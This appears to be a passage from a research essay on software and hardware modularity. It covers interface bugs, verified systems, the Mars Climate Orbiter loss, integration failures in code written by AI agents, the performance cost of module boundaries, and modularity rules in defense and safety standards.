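Tang and colleagues also found that more than half of the fixes were in "connectors", the modules that link one system to another, which made up less than 5% of the code. A reviewer looking for this kind of failure could start there. Existing tests seldom exercise connectors. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, for example, ran it with another system it depends on. To test how consistently Spark and a related system called Hive handle data, they wrote data through one interface and read it back through the same or a different one. They found 15 new discrepancies.

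### Bugs around verified code

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for failures that remain after a proof. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several computers, uses a complicated protocol to keep the copies consistent, and comes with a machine-checked proof that its code follows the protocol.

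Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reviewing and testing the systems and found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols. Eleven were in the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to its surroundings, such as the network and disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

Verdi, for instance, treated each read from the network as a client's whole request. Networks often deliver requests in pieces, and a partial request crashed the server. Verdi also erased its old backup before safely saving the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. The proof did not cover memory use, and a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

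The most worrying bug was in IronFleet's build tool. It stopped reading the verifier's output before reaching the message that the prover had crashed, and reported success. When this happened, it would approve any program, even one that asserted something false.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and the two sets of bugs were found in different ways. Protocol bugs made up about 2% of the sample, so 16 bugs drawn at random would include none about 70% of the time, even if proofs did nothing to prevent them.

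A fairer comparison uses only the 58 reports about communication, recovery, logging and protocols, functions that at least one of the verified systems also has. Protocol bugs make up 21% of these. At that rate, the chance that none of 11 bugs would be a protocol bug is about 8%. The stronger evidence is that Fonseca and colleagues searched the verified protocols for bugs for months, including bugs known from other systems, and found none.

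### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

Lockheed Martin built Mars Climate Orbiter and operated it from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how it was lost.

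The orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel built up momentum in the wheels, so the orbiter occasionally fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also changed its course slightly. Software on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote its output in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software calculated each push as only 22% of its actual size.

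The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the orbiter had a solar panel on only one side. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but dropped the plan without telling the navigators. If all the firings were alike, the missing 78% of each one added up to 8 to 11 times the total push the navigators had expected.

Several checks could have revealed the mistake, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) adds that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the interface specification properly.

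For the first four months of the flight, other errors made the files unusable, so the navigators estimated the effect of each firing from the firing times they received by email. They began using the files in April 1999, and within a week they noticed that the recorded pushes looked too small. They couldn't easily measure the true size, because their radio measurements showed motion towards or away from Earth and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways.

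The orbiter's own computer had been calculating the pushes correctly and sending the results to Earth. An early comparison might have exposed the problem, but the navigators didn't learn about these results until long after launch. They also discussed the discrepancies by email instead of filing the formal reports that would have made someone responsible for resolving them.

On September 15, the orbiter made a course correction that should have brought it within 226 kilometres of Mars. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate of its closest approach fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. Engineers thought the orbiter could survive at 80. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre, but nobody had completed the tests and procedures for one. On September 23, the signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never returned. Six days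 later, the team discovered the units error. Corrected calculations put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

### What a contract could have caught

The project already had a contract for the file, but that did not prevent the error. An automatic check of the file's format might not have caught it either, because 20 pound-seconds and 20 newton-seconds both appear as "20" in a column of numbers. A unit label would help only if the software carried the unit through its calculations. Otherwise, a programmer following the required format could have printed "newton-seconds" beside a value in pound-seconds.

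A test with a known answer would have caught the mistake. If a thruster pushes with 10 newtons for 2 seconds, the file should contain 20, but the faulty software would have written about 4.5. An automatic comparison with the orbiter's own figures would also have caught it, even after launch.

A contract that only specified how to record each firing would not have covered how often the thrusters fired. The navigators had assumed a rate, but nobody had promised to keep to it. A fuller contract could have set a maximum number of firings a week and required a warning if engineers changed the plan, but only if somebody had realized that the number mattered. With the right units, the extra firings would probably have done little harm, because the navigators would have known roughly how large each push was.

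No contract between the two programs would have prepared the team for an emergency manoeuvre. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes a NASA official who blamed the loss more on the failure to detect the error than on the error itself.

### Why a share can mislead

These cases show that failures between modules can be serious, but not that dividing a system into modules makes it less safe. Suppose a program has 100 faults, 90 of them inside modules and 10 between modules. The share between modules could rise to half for opposite reasons:

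| | Faults inside modules | Faults between modules | Total | Share between modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Better checking removes faults inside modules | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| A worse division adds faults between modules | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |

The results for verified systems fit the middle row. Proofs probably removed faults from the protocols, so most of the remaining ones were at the edges. But *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, a talk abstract by Xu and Sun (2024), says that as engineers build cloud services from smaller and simpler parts, the interactions between the parts become more complex and varied, which is closer to the bottom row.

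To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the total number of faults in modular and integrated versions of the same system. Neither Lutz nor Tang and colleagues had an integrated version to compare with.

### Coupling and defects in one large program

Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, comes closer by counting all the bug fixes in each file, wherever the faults came from. This MIT doctoral thesis covers eight releases of a commercial program from a company it calls Iron Bridge. Each release has about 12,000 files, which gives 94,364 observations in total.

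Sturtevant measured coupling by following chains of dependencies. If file A uses B and B uses C, then a change to C could affect A even though A doesn't use C directly. "Core" files depend on many others, and many others depend on them, either directly or through these chains. "Peripheral" files have few dependencies in either direction.

Core files could have more faults for reasons unrelated to coupling. They may be longer, which gives programmers more places to make mistakes. Age could distort the comparison too, since developers may have already found most of the faults in old files. Sturtevant therefore estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

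ln(expected bug fixes) = constant + 0.000233 × lines − 0.0656 × age in years + 0.407 × other changes + 1.226 (if the file is in the core)

The full equation also includes terms for the other types of file, the release and the complexity of the file's code. Because the equation gives the logarithm of the expected number of fixes, each term multiplies that number. A file in the core is expected to need e¹·²²⁶, or about 3.4, times as many fixes as an otherwise similar file in the periphery.

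An extra 1,000 lines multiplies the number of fixes by only 1.26. According to this equation, a peripheral file would need about 5,300 more lines to have as many fixes as an otherwise identical core file. The average file has about 550 lines. Each extra year of age reduces the number of fixes by about 6%. If core files tend to be older, failing to adjust for age would underestimate the harm from coupling.

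The equation can't correct for things Sturtevant didn't measure. Core files may do harder jobs, which would cause more mistakes in any design. Customers may also use these files more, which would expose their faults sooner. The thesis compares regions of one company's program and does not test whether making a file less coupled reduces its faults.

Coupling also seemed to slow developers down. Sturtevant compared each of 178 developers' output across releases, so that differences in skill between developers would not distort the result. The estimates imply that developers would write about half as many lines if they moved from the least coupled parts of the program to the most coupled. But developers wrote most of their code in core files, and in more than 200 of the 478 records they wrote over 90% of it there, so the estimate for work entirely outside the core depends on relatively little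 data. Lines of code are also a crude measure of useful work.

Iron Bridge later began dividing its program into modules with explicit interfaces. Its chief executive told Sturtevant that many teams had become much more effective after this work freed them from the rest of the code, but the thesis has no before-and-after measurements.

### When AI agents write the parts

Several groups have studied similar failures in code from AI agents. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of two agents that change the same online shop. One makes the shop faster by keeping copies of prices in memory, and makes the existing function for updating a price delete the old copy. The other adds a function that updates many prices at once but doesn't delete the old copies. Each change works alone, but with both in place, a customer can still see a price of 100 after the shop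 has reduced it to 80.

Xia and colleagues measured such failures by counting tests that passed with each change alone but failed with both. They first had agents redo pairs of related changes to Django, a tool for building websites. Their original method exaggerated the problem, partly because they ran only each change's own tests on it, but ran both sets on the combination. If one change broke the other's test by itself, they counted that as an interaction failure. Once they ran every test in every condition, only one of 834 runs had a real interaction failure.

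Xia and colleagues then created tasks in which a script changed a Django function while an agent wrote code that used the old version. In these tasks, 105 of 108 runs (97%) failed. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents cause such failures in ordinary work. The Django pairs came from changes that people had already reviewed and accepted, and that process had probably removed most conflicts. The other tasks were designed to create a conflict.

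*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports a manual classification of every failed run of Claude Opus 4.8 in its experiments. When one agent did all the work, 92% of failures came from code that didn't do what the tests required. When agents worked in parallel on complementary changes, 53% of failures came from halves that merged without a conflict but had mismatched names, function inputs or data formats. An agent working alone has no partner whose code could mismatch its own, so these percentages don't show whether dividing the work caused more failures overall.

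Agents also struggle when a task requires coordinated changes in several places. Each task in *CrossSWE* (2026) spans several repositories, which are separately stored collections of code. *CrossSWE* examined failed runs by hand and found that inconsistency between repositories was the most common cause of failure for all five models, accounting for 44.2% of the GPT model's failures and 29.2% of DeepSeek's. *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on large programs and found that the most common problem was changing some of the necessary files and modules but missing others.

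The result also depends on whether researchers count failed checks or affected runs. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) assigns a cause to each of 1,440 failed checks in software that teams of agents built from scratch. No single cause dominated. Security and data transport problems accounted for only 8.5% of the failed checks but appeared in nearly 80% of runs, because the teams often failed to connect their software to the separate system that provided secure connections.

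Using several agents can produce more modular code without preventing these failures. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program as one 7,728-line file, while a team using the same model divided it into 22 files. But the study traces one of the losses to an interface that no agent was responsible for, and the agents' own checks missed the faults. The choice of model also affected how modular the code was, since a single agent running the newer GPT-6.1 Sol produced 21 files.

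Agents can also interfere with each other through resources that are not part of any interface. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two agents that each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests. This coupling arose in the process of building the program, so a reviewer who read only the finished modules would not see it.

Better communication helps. When Xia and colleagues gave the agent a short, accurate message about the other change, it avoided the failure in 89 of 108 runs (82%). However, they wrote these messages based on completed changes, and agents working at the same time may not yet know what they will change. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination*, the agents discussed the right subjects but sent messages early and read them late.

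*The Specification Gap* (2026) tests how much a shared specification helps when two agents write parts of the same program. More complete specifications made the parts more likely to fit together, though some difficulty remained even with full ones. When the specification contained only "Publish positions", each agent chose its own way to store the job advertisements, and the parts didn't work together. Telling both to add each position to a list called "job_listings" solved this. The study concludes that contracts for agents may need to specify how the program stores its data. Parnas's approach would make this unnecessary, because one module would control the list and the other agent's code would call a function to add a position.

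## How much performance does modularity cost?

If one module has sole control of a list, every other module has to call that module to use the list, and each call takes time. In a machine, the joints or connectors between modules similarly add weight and take up space. Measurements of this overhead range from almost nothing to more than eight times the computing power.

### Phones, computers and a blended aircraft

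Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, tested whether products that have to be light and compact are less modular than similar products that don't. They took apart a desk phone and a mobile phone from the 1990s, and a desktop computer and a laptop from about 2000. For each product, they made a design structure matrix with a 1 wherever two parts connect and a 0 everywhere else. They then calculated the matrix's singular values, a list of numbers that shows how far a few highly connected parts dominate the pattern. Their index of modularity is

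SMI = 1 − (1 / (*N* *s*₁)) × Σ *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₊₁), summed from *i* = 1 to *N* − 1,

where *N* is the number of parts and *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*_N are the singular values in falling order. A result near 0 indicates an integrated design and a result near 1 a modular one.

Suppose a product has seven parts and each connects to all the others. The singular values are one 6 and six 1s. The first term of the sum is 6 × (6 − 1) = 30 and the others are zero, so the index is 1 − 30/(7 × 6), or 0.29. If the seven parts instead form a chain, each connected only to its neighbours, the index is 0.82.

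The table gives the results for the four products, with two other measures that Hölttä and colleagues used.

| Product | SMI | Functions per component | Connectivity between modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 0.87 | 4.07 | 0.13 |
| Mobile phone | 0.78 | 4.64 | 0.25 |
| Desktop computer | 0.87 | 4.43 | 0.03 |
| Laptop | 0.84 | 6.00 | 0.15 |

The portable products, a mobile phone and a laptop, are less modular on every measure. The upper case connects to almost every other part in the phone, and the motherboard does the same in the laptop.

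Two pairs of products are weak evidence, since both pairs would match the prediction one time in four if chance alone decided which product in each pair scored lower. The index also has flaws. It gives 0.86 to a chain of eight parts but only 0.75 to two separate modules of four fully interconnected parts each. Its value tends to rise with the number of parts, so a chain of 15 scores 0.92. The desktop had more parts than the laptop, which could account for some of the small difference in their scores.

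These figures measure modularity, not performance. They suggest that engineers give up some modularity to make a product portable, but nobody built a more modular laptop to measure the added weight.

An aircraft study that Hölttä and colleagues cite estimates a difference in performance. In a conventional airliner, the wings provide lift, the tube-shaped body holds the passengers and the tail helps control the aircraft. Boeing's blended-wing design merges these parts into one broad body that does all three jobs. For about 480 passengers and a range of 8,700 nautical miles, Boeing projected that the blended-wing aircraft would weigh 18% less at takeoff than a conventional design from Airbus and burn 32% less fuel per seat. However, the blended-wing aircraft existed only as a concept, and the two designs differ in more than their modularity.

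### Why power makes modules expensive

In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2002), an engineer at MIT, explains why an aircraft should lose more from modular design than a computer chip does. A digital chip processes signals and uses power only to represent information, whereas an engine's purpose is to deliver power.

Parts are harder to design separately when they draw a lot of power from each other. An element in a digital chip draws almost no power from the element before it, so it behaves the same way in a large circuit as it does alone. A propeller draws a great deal of power from its turbine, and each changes how the other runs. Whitney calculates that for a turbine and propeller to be as independent as two chip elements, the turbine would have to be the size of a house and the propeller the size of a small cooling fan. Engineers have to match the two, so they can't design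 either one separately. A contract for the turbine would have to cover its behaviour under every load a propeller might put on it.

Mechanical parts also tend to do several jobs. The outer case of a car's automatic transmission carries loads, holds fluid, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position. A separate part for each job would make the transmission too big and heavy. Interfaces add further weight when they have to carry power, as in an engine, where the connections have no spare capacity. The pins that connect a disk drive to a computer are already much stronger than their signals require, because they have to survive being plugged in, so giving them a standard shape reduces performance very little.

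Unwanted effects are also harder to contain in mechanical systems than in digital chips. A 5-volt chip reads anything up to 0.5 volts as a 0, so small disturbances disappear at the next circuit element. A jet engine's rotor, however, will explode unless engineers balance it to within about a hundredth of a percent.

Whitney argues from physics and examples, and he doesn't measure how much performance any machine loses to modularity. But his argument is a good reason not to apply the same modularity requirement to engines and software.

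### Separate programs and merged ones

Companies often divide a web application into microservices, separate programs that send each other messages over a network. In *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (2023), Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues at Google rewrote an application made of eleven microservices so that the components could run separately or together. The table shows what each version needed to handle 10,000 requests a second.

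| Version | Processor cores | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Original microservices | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Rewritten, components still separate | 28 | 2.66 ms |
| Rewritten, components merged into one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

The drop from 78 cores to 28 came mostly from simpler messages. All the rewritten components run the same version of the program, so their messages don't need a label on each piece of data. Merging the components then replaced those messages with ordinary function calls, which saved another 19 cores and made the application seven times as fast.

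The merged program's source code still has eleven components that use each other only through stated interfaces, so a reviewer can still read it module by module. Miraglia (2014), in *Systems Architectures and Innovation*, argues that it is misleading to treat modularity and integration as opposites. This program is a good example because it runs as an integrated whole even though its source code is modular.

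One drawback of merging is that a crash in one component can now stop all eleven. The savings would be smaller in an application whose components spend most of their time on long calculations instead of exchanging messages.

### The dispute over microkernels

Operating systems provide a longer record of how enforced boundaries affect performance. Linux runs its file system, device drivers and other services inside one large core program, the kernel. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and puts the other services in separate programs, so that a faulty driver can't corrupt the file system. An early modular system from the 1990s had 13% lower network throughput than ordinary systems, and an early attempt to divide Linux reduced file-system throughput by about 18%.

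*Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes HongMeng, a microkernel that Huawei has installed on tens of millions of devices. The paper measures how long it takes to handle a page fault, which occurs when a program needs data that isn't yet available in its memory. If the data belongs to a file, both the memory manager and the file system must take part.

| Arrangement | Processor cycles per page fault |
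|---|---|
| Services separate | 7,092 |
| Services merged, each with its own records | 5,290 |
| Services merged, with shared records | 3,785 |
| Linux | 3,432 |

Separating the services nearly doubled the time. Just over half of the extra time came from calls across the boundary, and the rest from keeping two sets of records about the same data.

Chen and colleagues also used a lighter boundary that sandboxes services inside the kernel. The services share the kernel's memory space, but the hardware stops each one from reading or changing another's part of it. This halved the time for a call between services. However, the hardware supports only a few such divisions (16 on Intel processors and 4 with the method they used on Arm), and the arrangement gives attackers more to exploit.

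The total slowdown depends on how often programs cross a boundary. When every service was separate, phones averaged 41,000 calls between services per second, while routers averaged only 600. Huawei therefore merges the file system and memory manager on phones but can keep them separate on other devices. Huawei's phones start apps 17% faster than equivalent phones running Linux, even though most services on the Huawei phones remain isolated.

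Gernot Heiser, who has long worked on the microkernel seL4, disputes that boundaries have to slow a system down much. In conference slides, Chen (2024) put the slowdown from frequent calls on phones at two to three times. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, calculated a far smaller overhead from Chen and colleagues' own figures. A busy phone makes 61,000 requests to its operating system a second. If each request needs two round trips between services, at about 1,000 cycles per round trip, the total is 122 million cycles a second. A phone with four 3 GHz cores running at a quarter of their capacity uses 3 billion cycles a second, so the boundaries would add about 4% to its processor load.

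Heiser's estimate covers only the switching between services, not the duplicate records that accounted for nearly half of HongMeng's extra time on page faults. Dividing the work differently might avoid those records, so they are stronger evidence against HongMeng's original boundaries than against boundaries in general.

Heiser's group has also built LionsOS, a highly modular operating system based on seL4. According to Heiser (2024), LionsOS switches between programs 14 times for each network packet, while Linux switches twice. Yet *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that LionsOS handled a full gigabit a second using about two thirds of one processor core, while Linux used the whole core to handle half as much. To measure directly how much a boundary between components affects performance, Heiser and colleagues added a component that only passed packets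 along, and found that it made almost no difference.

LionsOS's developers credit its speed to simple components that each do one job, with rules written for a particular device, whereas Linux has to suit everything from phones to servers. A contributor to the forum thread *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels* objects that similar tests mostly compare the two systems' networking code, since Linux's version supports many more connections and processor cores. LionsOS was slower than Linux on a test that opened more than five files in the same directory, because it didn't store directory information for reuse. Genode, another highly modular system, reached only about a tenth of LionsOS's network throughput. Modularity alone evidently doesn't determine speed, and a simple system built for one purpose can gain more from its simplicity than it loses at the boundaries between components.

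### Chips arranged in blocks

Chip designers can use a hierarchical layout, in which software arranges each block of the chip separately and then leaves it fixed. In a flattened layout, the software arranges all the blocks together, ignoring their boundaries. This takes more computing, but it lets the software shorten wires or move components across those boundaries.

Suppose a signal takes 0.3 nanoseconds to pass through block A and 0.6 through block B. The whole path would fit in a clock cycle of 0.9 nanoseconds. But if the designers gave each block half of the cycle before they knew how long each would need, block B would require a cycle of 1.2 nanoseconds, and the chip would run 25% slower. They could keep the blocks separate and recover all of that speed by giving A a third of the cycle and B two thirds. The loss comes as much from badly chosen time limits as from the boundary between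 the blocks.

Whitney describes an older version of this tradeoff in chip design. Until about 1980, designers could shape each device on a chip to fit the available space. Later they combined standard devices on a grid, which wastes some space but lets a few hundred people design a processor with millions of parts. AI systems could make custom shapes practical again, since the main obstacle was the amount of human work. The AI-designed radio chips already move in that direction.

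### Does dividing the work help AI systems write code?

Requiring modularity might also make AI-written programs less accurate, or more accurate if dividing a problem helps the AI system solve it. *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation* (Kang, Seo and Kim, 2024) tested whether language models write better code after seeing modular examples. Earlier researchers had reported that they do, but had used another model to rewrite the examples, and the rewriting might have improved the examples in other ways.

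Kang and colleagues therefore had people undo the division in the rewritten examples by copying each function's code back to the place that called it. The resulting pairs of examples differed in little except modularity. The table shows the percentage of programming-contest problems that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | After modular examples | After undivided examples |
|---|---|---|
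| Code Llama 7B | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.3% | 14.4% |

Kang and colleagues tested only the two smallest models on a second set of problems, where modular examples gave slightly better results. They concluded that modularity was not a main factor in how well the models performed.

Their measure of modularity was crude. They counted the independent paths through a program, divided by five and rounded down to get an ideal number of functions. By this rule, a program with 20 paths should have four functions, so it scores 0.5 if it has only two. The score doesn't measure whether the functions have narrow interfaces or hide design decisions.

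*MoT* (Pan and Zhang, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. In its method, also called MoT, a model divides a problem into three levels of subtasks and explains each one before writing any code. Compared with asking for the program directly, this raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 59.9% to 73.9% on a set of short Python problems and from 26.7% to 38.3% on recent contest problems. On tasks that required writing a whole repository, the share of tests passed rose from 12.2% to 25.8%. Adding a fourth level made the results worse, which suggests that an AI system can divide a problem too finely.

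Much of this gain may come from planning in general. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved 75.3% of the contest problems with MoT and 74.2% when it reasoned step by step. Pan and Zhang also tried to isolate the effect of modularity by removing it from their method, but DeepSeek-R1 then solved only 58.5% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 93.3% when given no special instructions. The altered instructions must have hurt its performance in some other way, so this comparison can't show how much modularity helped.

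The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Kang and colleagues changed the examples and Pan and Zhang changed the planning. Pan and Zhang's method, MoT, lets the model combine simple subtasks in the final code. Neither study compared programs that had to be modular with unrestricted ones, and both used models much weaker than today's best.

### Checking one version and running another

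Google's merged application suggests a way to avoid much of the performance loss. People can check a modular version while a computer runs an integrated version made from it, as long as somebody shows that the two behave the same.

A verified compiler, like the one in Chlipala's layered proofs, adds no new behaviour to the programs it translates. It can copy one module's code into another or remove a repeated calculation, and anything reviewers proved about the modular source's permitted behaviours still holds, so they don't have to read the merged version.

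An equivalence check instead covers one pair of versions. It doesn't matter who or what merged the modules, so people could let an untrusted AI system do it. According to Heiser and colleagues, the developers of seL4 used a check of this kind to prove that the kernel's machine code has the same meaning as its verified C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Merging the two steps of the *median* function, which sorts a list and takes the middle number, can make it faster. Sorting 1,001 numbers takes about 8,700 comparisons with a good method, but a method called quickselect can find the middle number in about 3,400 on average, without sorting the whole list. An ordinary compiler would be unlikely to make this change, because it would have to replace the whole method, but an AI system might.

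An equivalence check would then have to show that both versions return the same number for every list of odd length. It would also have to compare their side effects. Quickselect normally rearranges the list it searches, so a merged version could return the right number but violate the contract's requirement that the list stay unchanged.

Engineers can automate the comparison for digital circuits. They connect both versions to the same inputs and join each pair of matching outputs with an XOR, which gives 1 when the two outputs differ. The circuits are equivalent if no input makes any XOR give 1. With 64 inputs there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, far too many to try, so a program called a solver analyzes the logic instead. This is easier when the solver can match similar internal signals in the two circuits, but extensive merging removes many of these signals. For circuits with memory,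 the check must also compare what each circuit stores from step to step.

An AI system's judgment about whether two programs are equivalent is a poor substitute for a proof. In tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to recognize equivalent programs.

The comparison must also cover everything reviewers relied on when they approved the modular version. Google's separate and merged components may give identical answers while everything works, but they behave differently when a component crashes. Secrecy also needs its own check, as it needs a separate proof in Chlipala's layered approach.

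HongMeng shows why people may not check that the separate and merged versions of a system are equivalent. Its developers had a tool that could automatically convert shared records into calls between separate services, but the converted version was too slow, so they wrote both versions by hand. Without an equivalence check, reviewing one version doesn't establish that the other is correct.

### Designs with no modular version to compare

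Engineers would have to verify a blended-wing airliner's integrated design directly against its specification. They could not verify a conventional airliner and then compile it into a blended-wing one, because the two aircraft are supposed to fly differently. Whitney notes that no analysis based on a single physical effect can describe how a mechanical part behaves, and that cracks and fatigue can depend on details too small to model. Engineers therefore have to test the whole machine, and test it again whenever they replace a part.

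The AI-designed radio chips present a similar difficulty. Their signals vary continuously, so engineers can compare two versions only within some tolerance and over a chosen range of conditions. The chips also have no modular original with the same performance. An end-to-end driving system also lacks one, because its developers never wrote down the rules its neural network follows.

For designs like these, customers have to either require modules and accept whatever performance is lost, or choose the integrated design and rely on tests of the finished product.

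## What happens when modularity is made a rule?

The US Department of Defense must by law require modular designs. Its weapon programs are the largest record of what engineers deliver when ordered to make a design modular.

### A law written for upgrades

The 2017 defense act required major weapon programs to use a "modular open system approach" if they entered development after January 1, 2019. The 2021 act extended this to all other weapon programs. Under the U.S. Code, the design must let suppliers add, remove or replace a weapon's major components throughout its life, and the interfaces should follow widely supported standards where suitable ones exist. Programs have to do this "to the maximum extent practicable."

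Congress's stated aims were incremental development, competition, innovation and interoperability. For example, if an aircraft's radar connects through a standard interface, the Air Force can buy the next radar from a different company. The stated aims don't include making weapons easier to check. The law requires "verification" only that the interfaces follow the standards or that the contractor has delivered the required descriptions of them. A new radar could pass this check and still overheat the computer next to it.

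The interface descriptions could still help reviewers. Contractors have to specify, in machine-readable form, which values may pass between components, and document what each field means. Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, reports that the latest defense act strengthened the definition by requiring non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces. But the Mars Climate Orbiter project also had a written description of its thruster file, which nobody enforced.

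### What the auditors found

In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 20 weapon programs that began after the 2017 act. Fourteen reported using a modular open approach at least to some extent. None of the 20 could document a formal analysis of the approach's costs and benefits, and Pentagon policy did not explicitly require one. Officials mostly considered development costs and delays, although buying a weapon may account for only 30% of its lifetime cost.

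Programs could avoid the modularity requirement by deciding that a modular design was not "practicable." The team replacing the B-52 bomber's radar first planned a modular design, but then had to use an existing radar to save money. Making that radar modular would have cost an estimated $40 million to $60 million, and officials decided after an informal analysis that this was not practicable. Even without that work, test failures and other problems later delayed the program by ten months.

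Two other programs are easier to compare because both adapt the same Navy missile. The Navy's program decided it could not afford a modular design, and officials couldn't recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force's program also proposed to keep the existing systems inside a new body. Air Force acquisition leaders rejected that plan and told the program to make the missile modular, and the program requested and received money to do so. The law applied to both services, so the difference came from leaders requiring a modular design and funding it.

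Programs that reported complying often left out the details. Only four specified the minimum set of major components when they asked companies for proposals. The Navy's Constellation frigate is one of the 14, but none of its three main planning documents identified the major components the program was responsible for. The frigate may still turn out to be modular, but nobody could check that from the documents. Officials who should have caught such gaps told GAO they had limited capacity to review plans for modularity and left the job to subordinates.

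Even a complete plan would not cover every interface. GAO advises programs to use open standards only at key interfaces, such as those next to parts likely to change or fail, because managing hundreds or thousands of interfaces would be impractical. Under the U.S. Code, the program officer determines how modular a weapon should be. A reviewer looking for dangerous faults might choose different interfaces, including some between parts that nobody expects to replace.

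GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 13 of 19 major programs and 16 of 23 faster ones expected to fully follow its recommended modular practices. The combined share is 69%, compared with 70% in the earlier audit. These figures can't show whether compliance has changed, because the two reports cover different programs, ask somewhat different questions, and rely on what programs say about themselves.

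Two programs told GAO that their greatest difficulty was that modularity policies and standards changed while they were already verifying their designs, so for them the rule made verification harder. A customer who requires an AI system to use certain interfaces should therefore settle on one version of the standard before the work begins.

The department has since implemented three of the 2025 audit's 14 recommendations. In June 2026 it told GAO that it was not developing a way to estimate the costs and benefits of modularity. It also planned to stop setting modularity requirements in policy and rely on its leaders' expectations instead, although the law still applies.

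### Rules written for safety

Safety standards come closer to requiring modules to make checking easier. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. ISO 26262 lists verifiability among the properties a software architecture should have. It recommends components of limited size, small interfaces and loose coupling, and recommends loose coupling more strongly where failure would be more dangerous. IEC 61508 "highly recommends" limits on module size and fully defined interfaces at all four of its safety levels.

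Neither standard sets one numerical limit for every project. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to balance small size and loose coupling against other goals, and to justify any alternative method they use. This allows as much judgment as the word "practicable" does, but an assessor can challenge the justification. The recommendations reflect the opinions of expert committees, not measurements of how many faults each principle prevents.

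ISO 26262 also gives engineers a reason to want boundaries that work. Suppose a car's brake controller shares a computer with its entertainment display. Engineers must develop the display's software to the same demanding standard as the brakes unless they have evidence that its faults can't interfere with the brakes through memory, timing or the exchange of data. A customer could similarly offer an AI system's operators a lighter review for any module that they can show is isolated from the dangerous ones.

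### Whether approved modules save work

DO-297, a 2005 aviation guidance document, describes how to approve an aircraft's electronics in stages. Aircraft used to have a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share one computer, which gives each a fixed region of memory and fixed periods of processor time. Authorities can accept the computer, then each application, then the combination, and finally its installation in the aircraft. A manufacturer that reuses an accepted module can also reuse the evidence for that module, as long as it shows that the new aircraft stays within the conditions under which the module was accepted.

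Suppose that checking a module takes 1,000 hours, of which 700 concern the module itself and 300 concern how it fits into one aircraft. Staged approval adds 400 hours to prepare the evidence for reuse, so the first aircraft takes 1,400 hours instead of 1,000. Each further aircraft then needs only the 300-hour check, so the total is 1,700 hours instead of 2,000 for two aircraft, and 2,300 instead of 4,000 for four. Staged approval saves work only when somebody reuses the module unchanged. DO-297 sets out the procedure but contains no measurements of how much work manufacturers saved.

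Evidence from weapon programs is also thin. The Army's aviation office hired a consultant to analyze reusing parts across its aircraft. Officials told GAO that the analysis generally supported the idea that reuse saves money, but nobody had validated it, and it didn't cover hours of verification.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows why the 300 hours matter. Its engineers reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4, but nobody had tested it with the new rocket's trajectory. The software converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up that speed much faster, so the number didn't fit. Both navigation computers shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Ariane 5 didn't need the failed calculation after liftoff.

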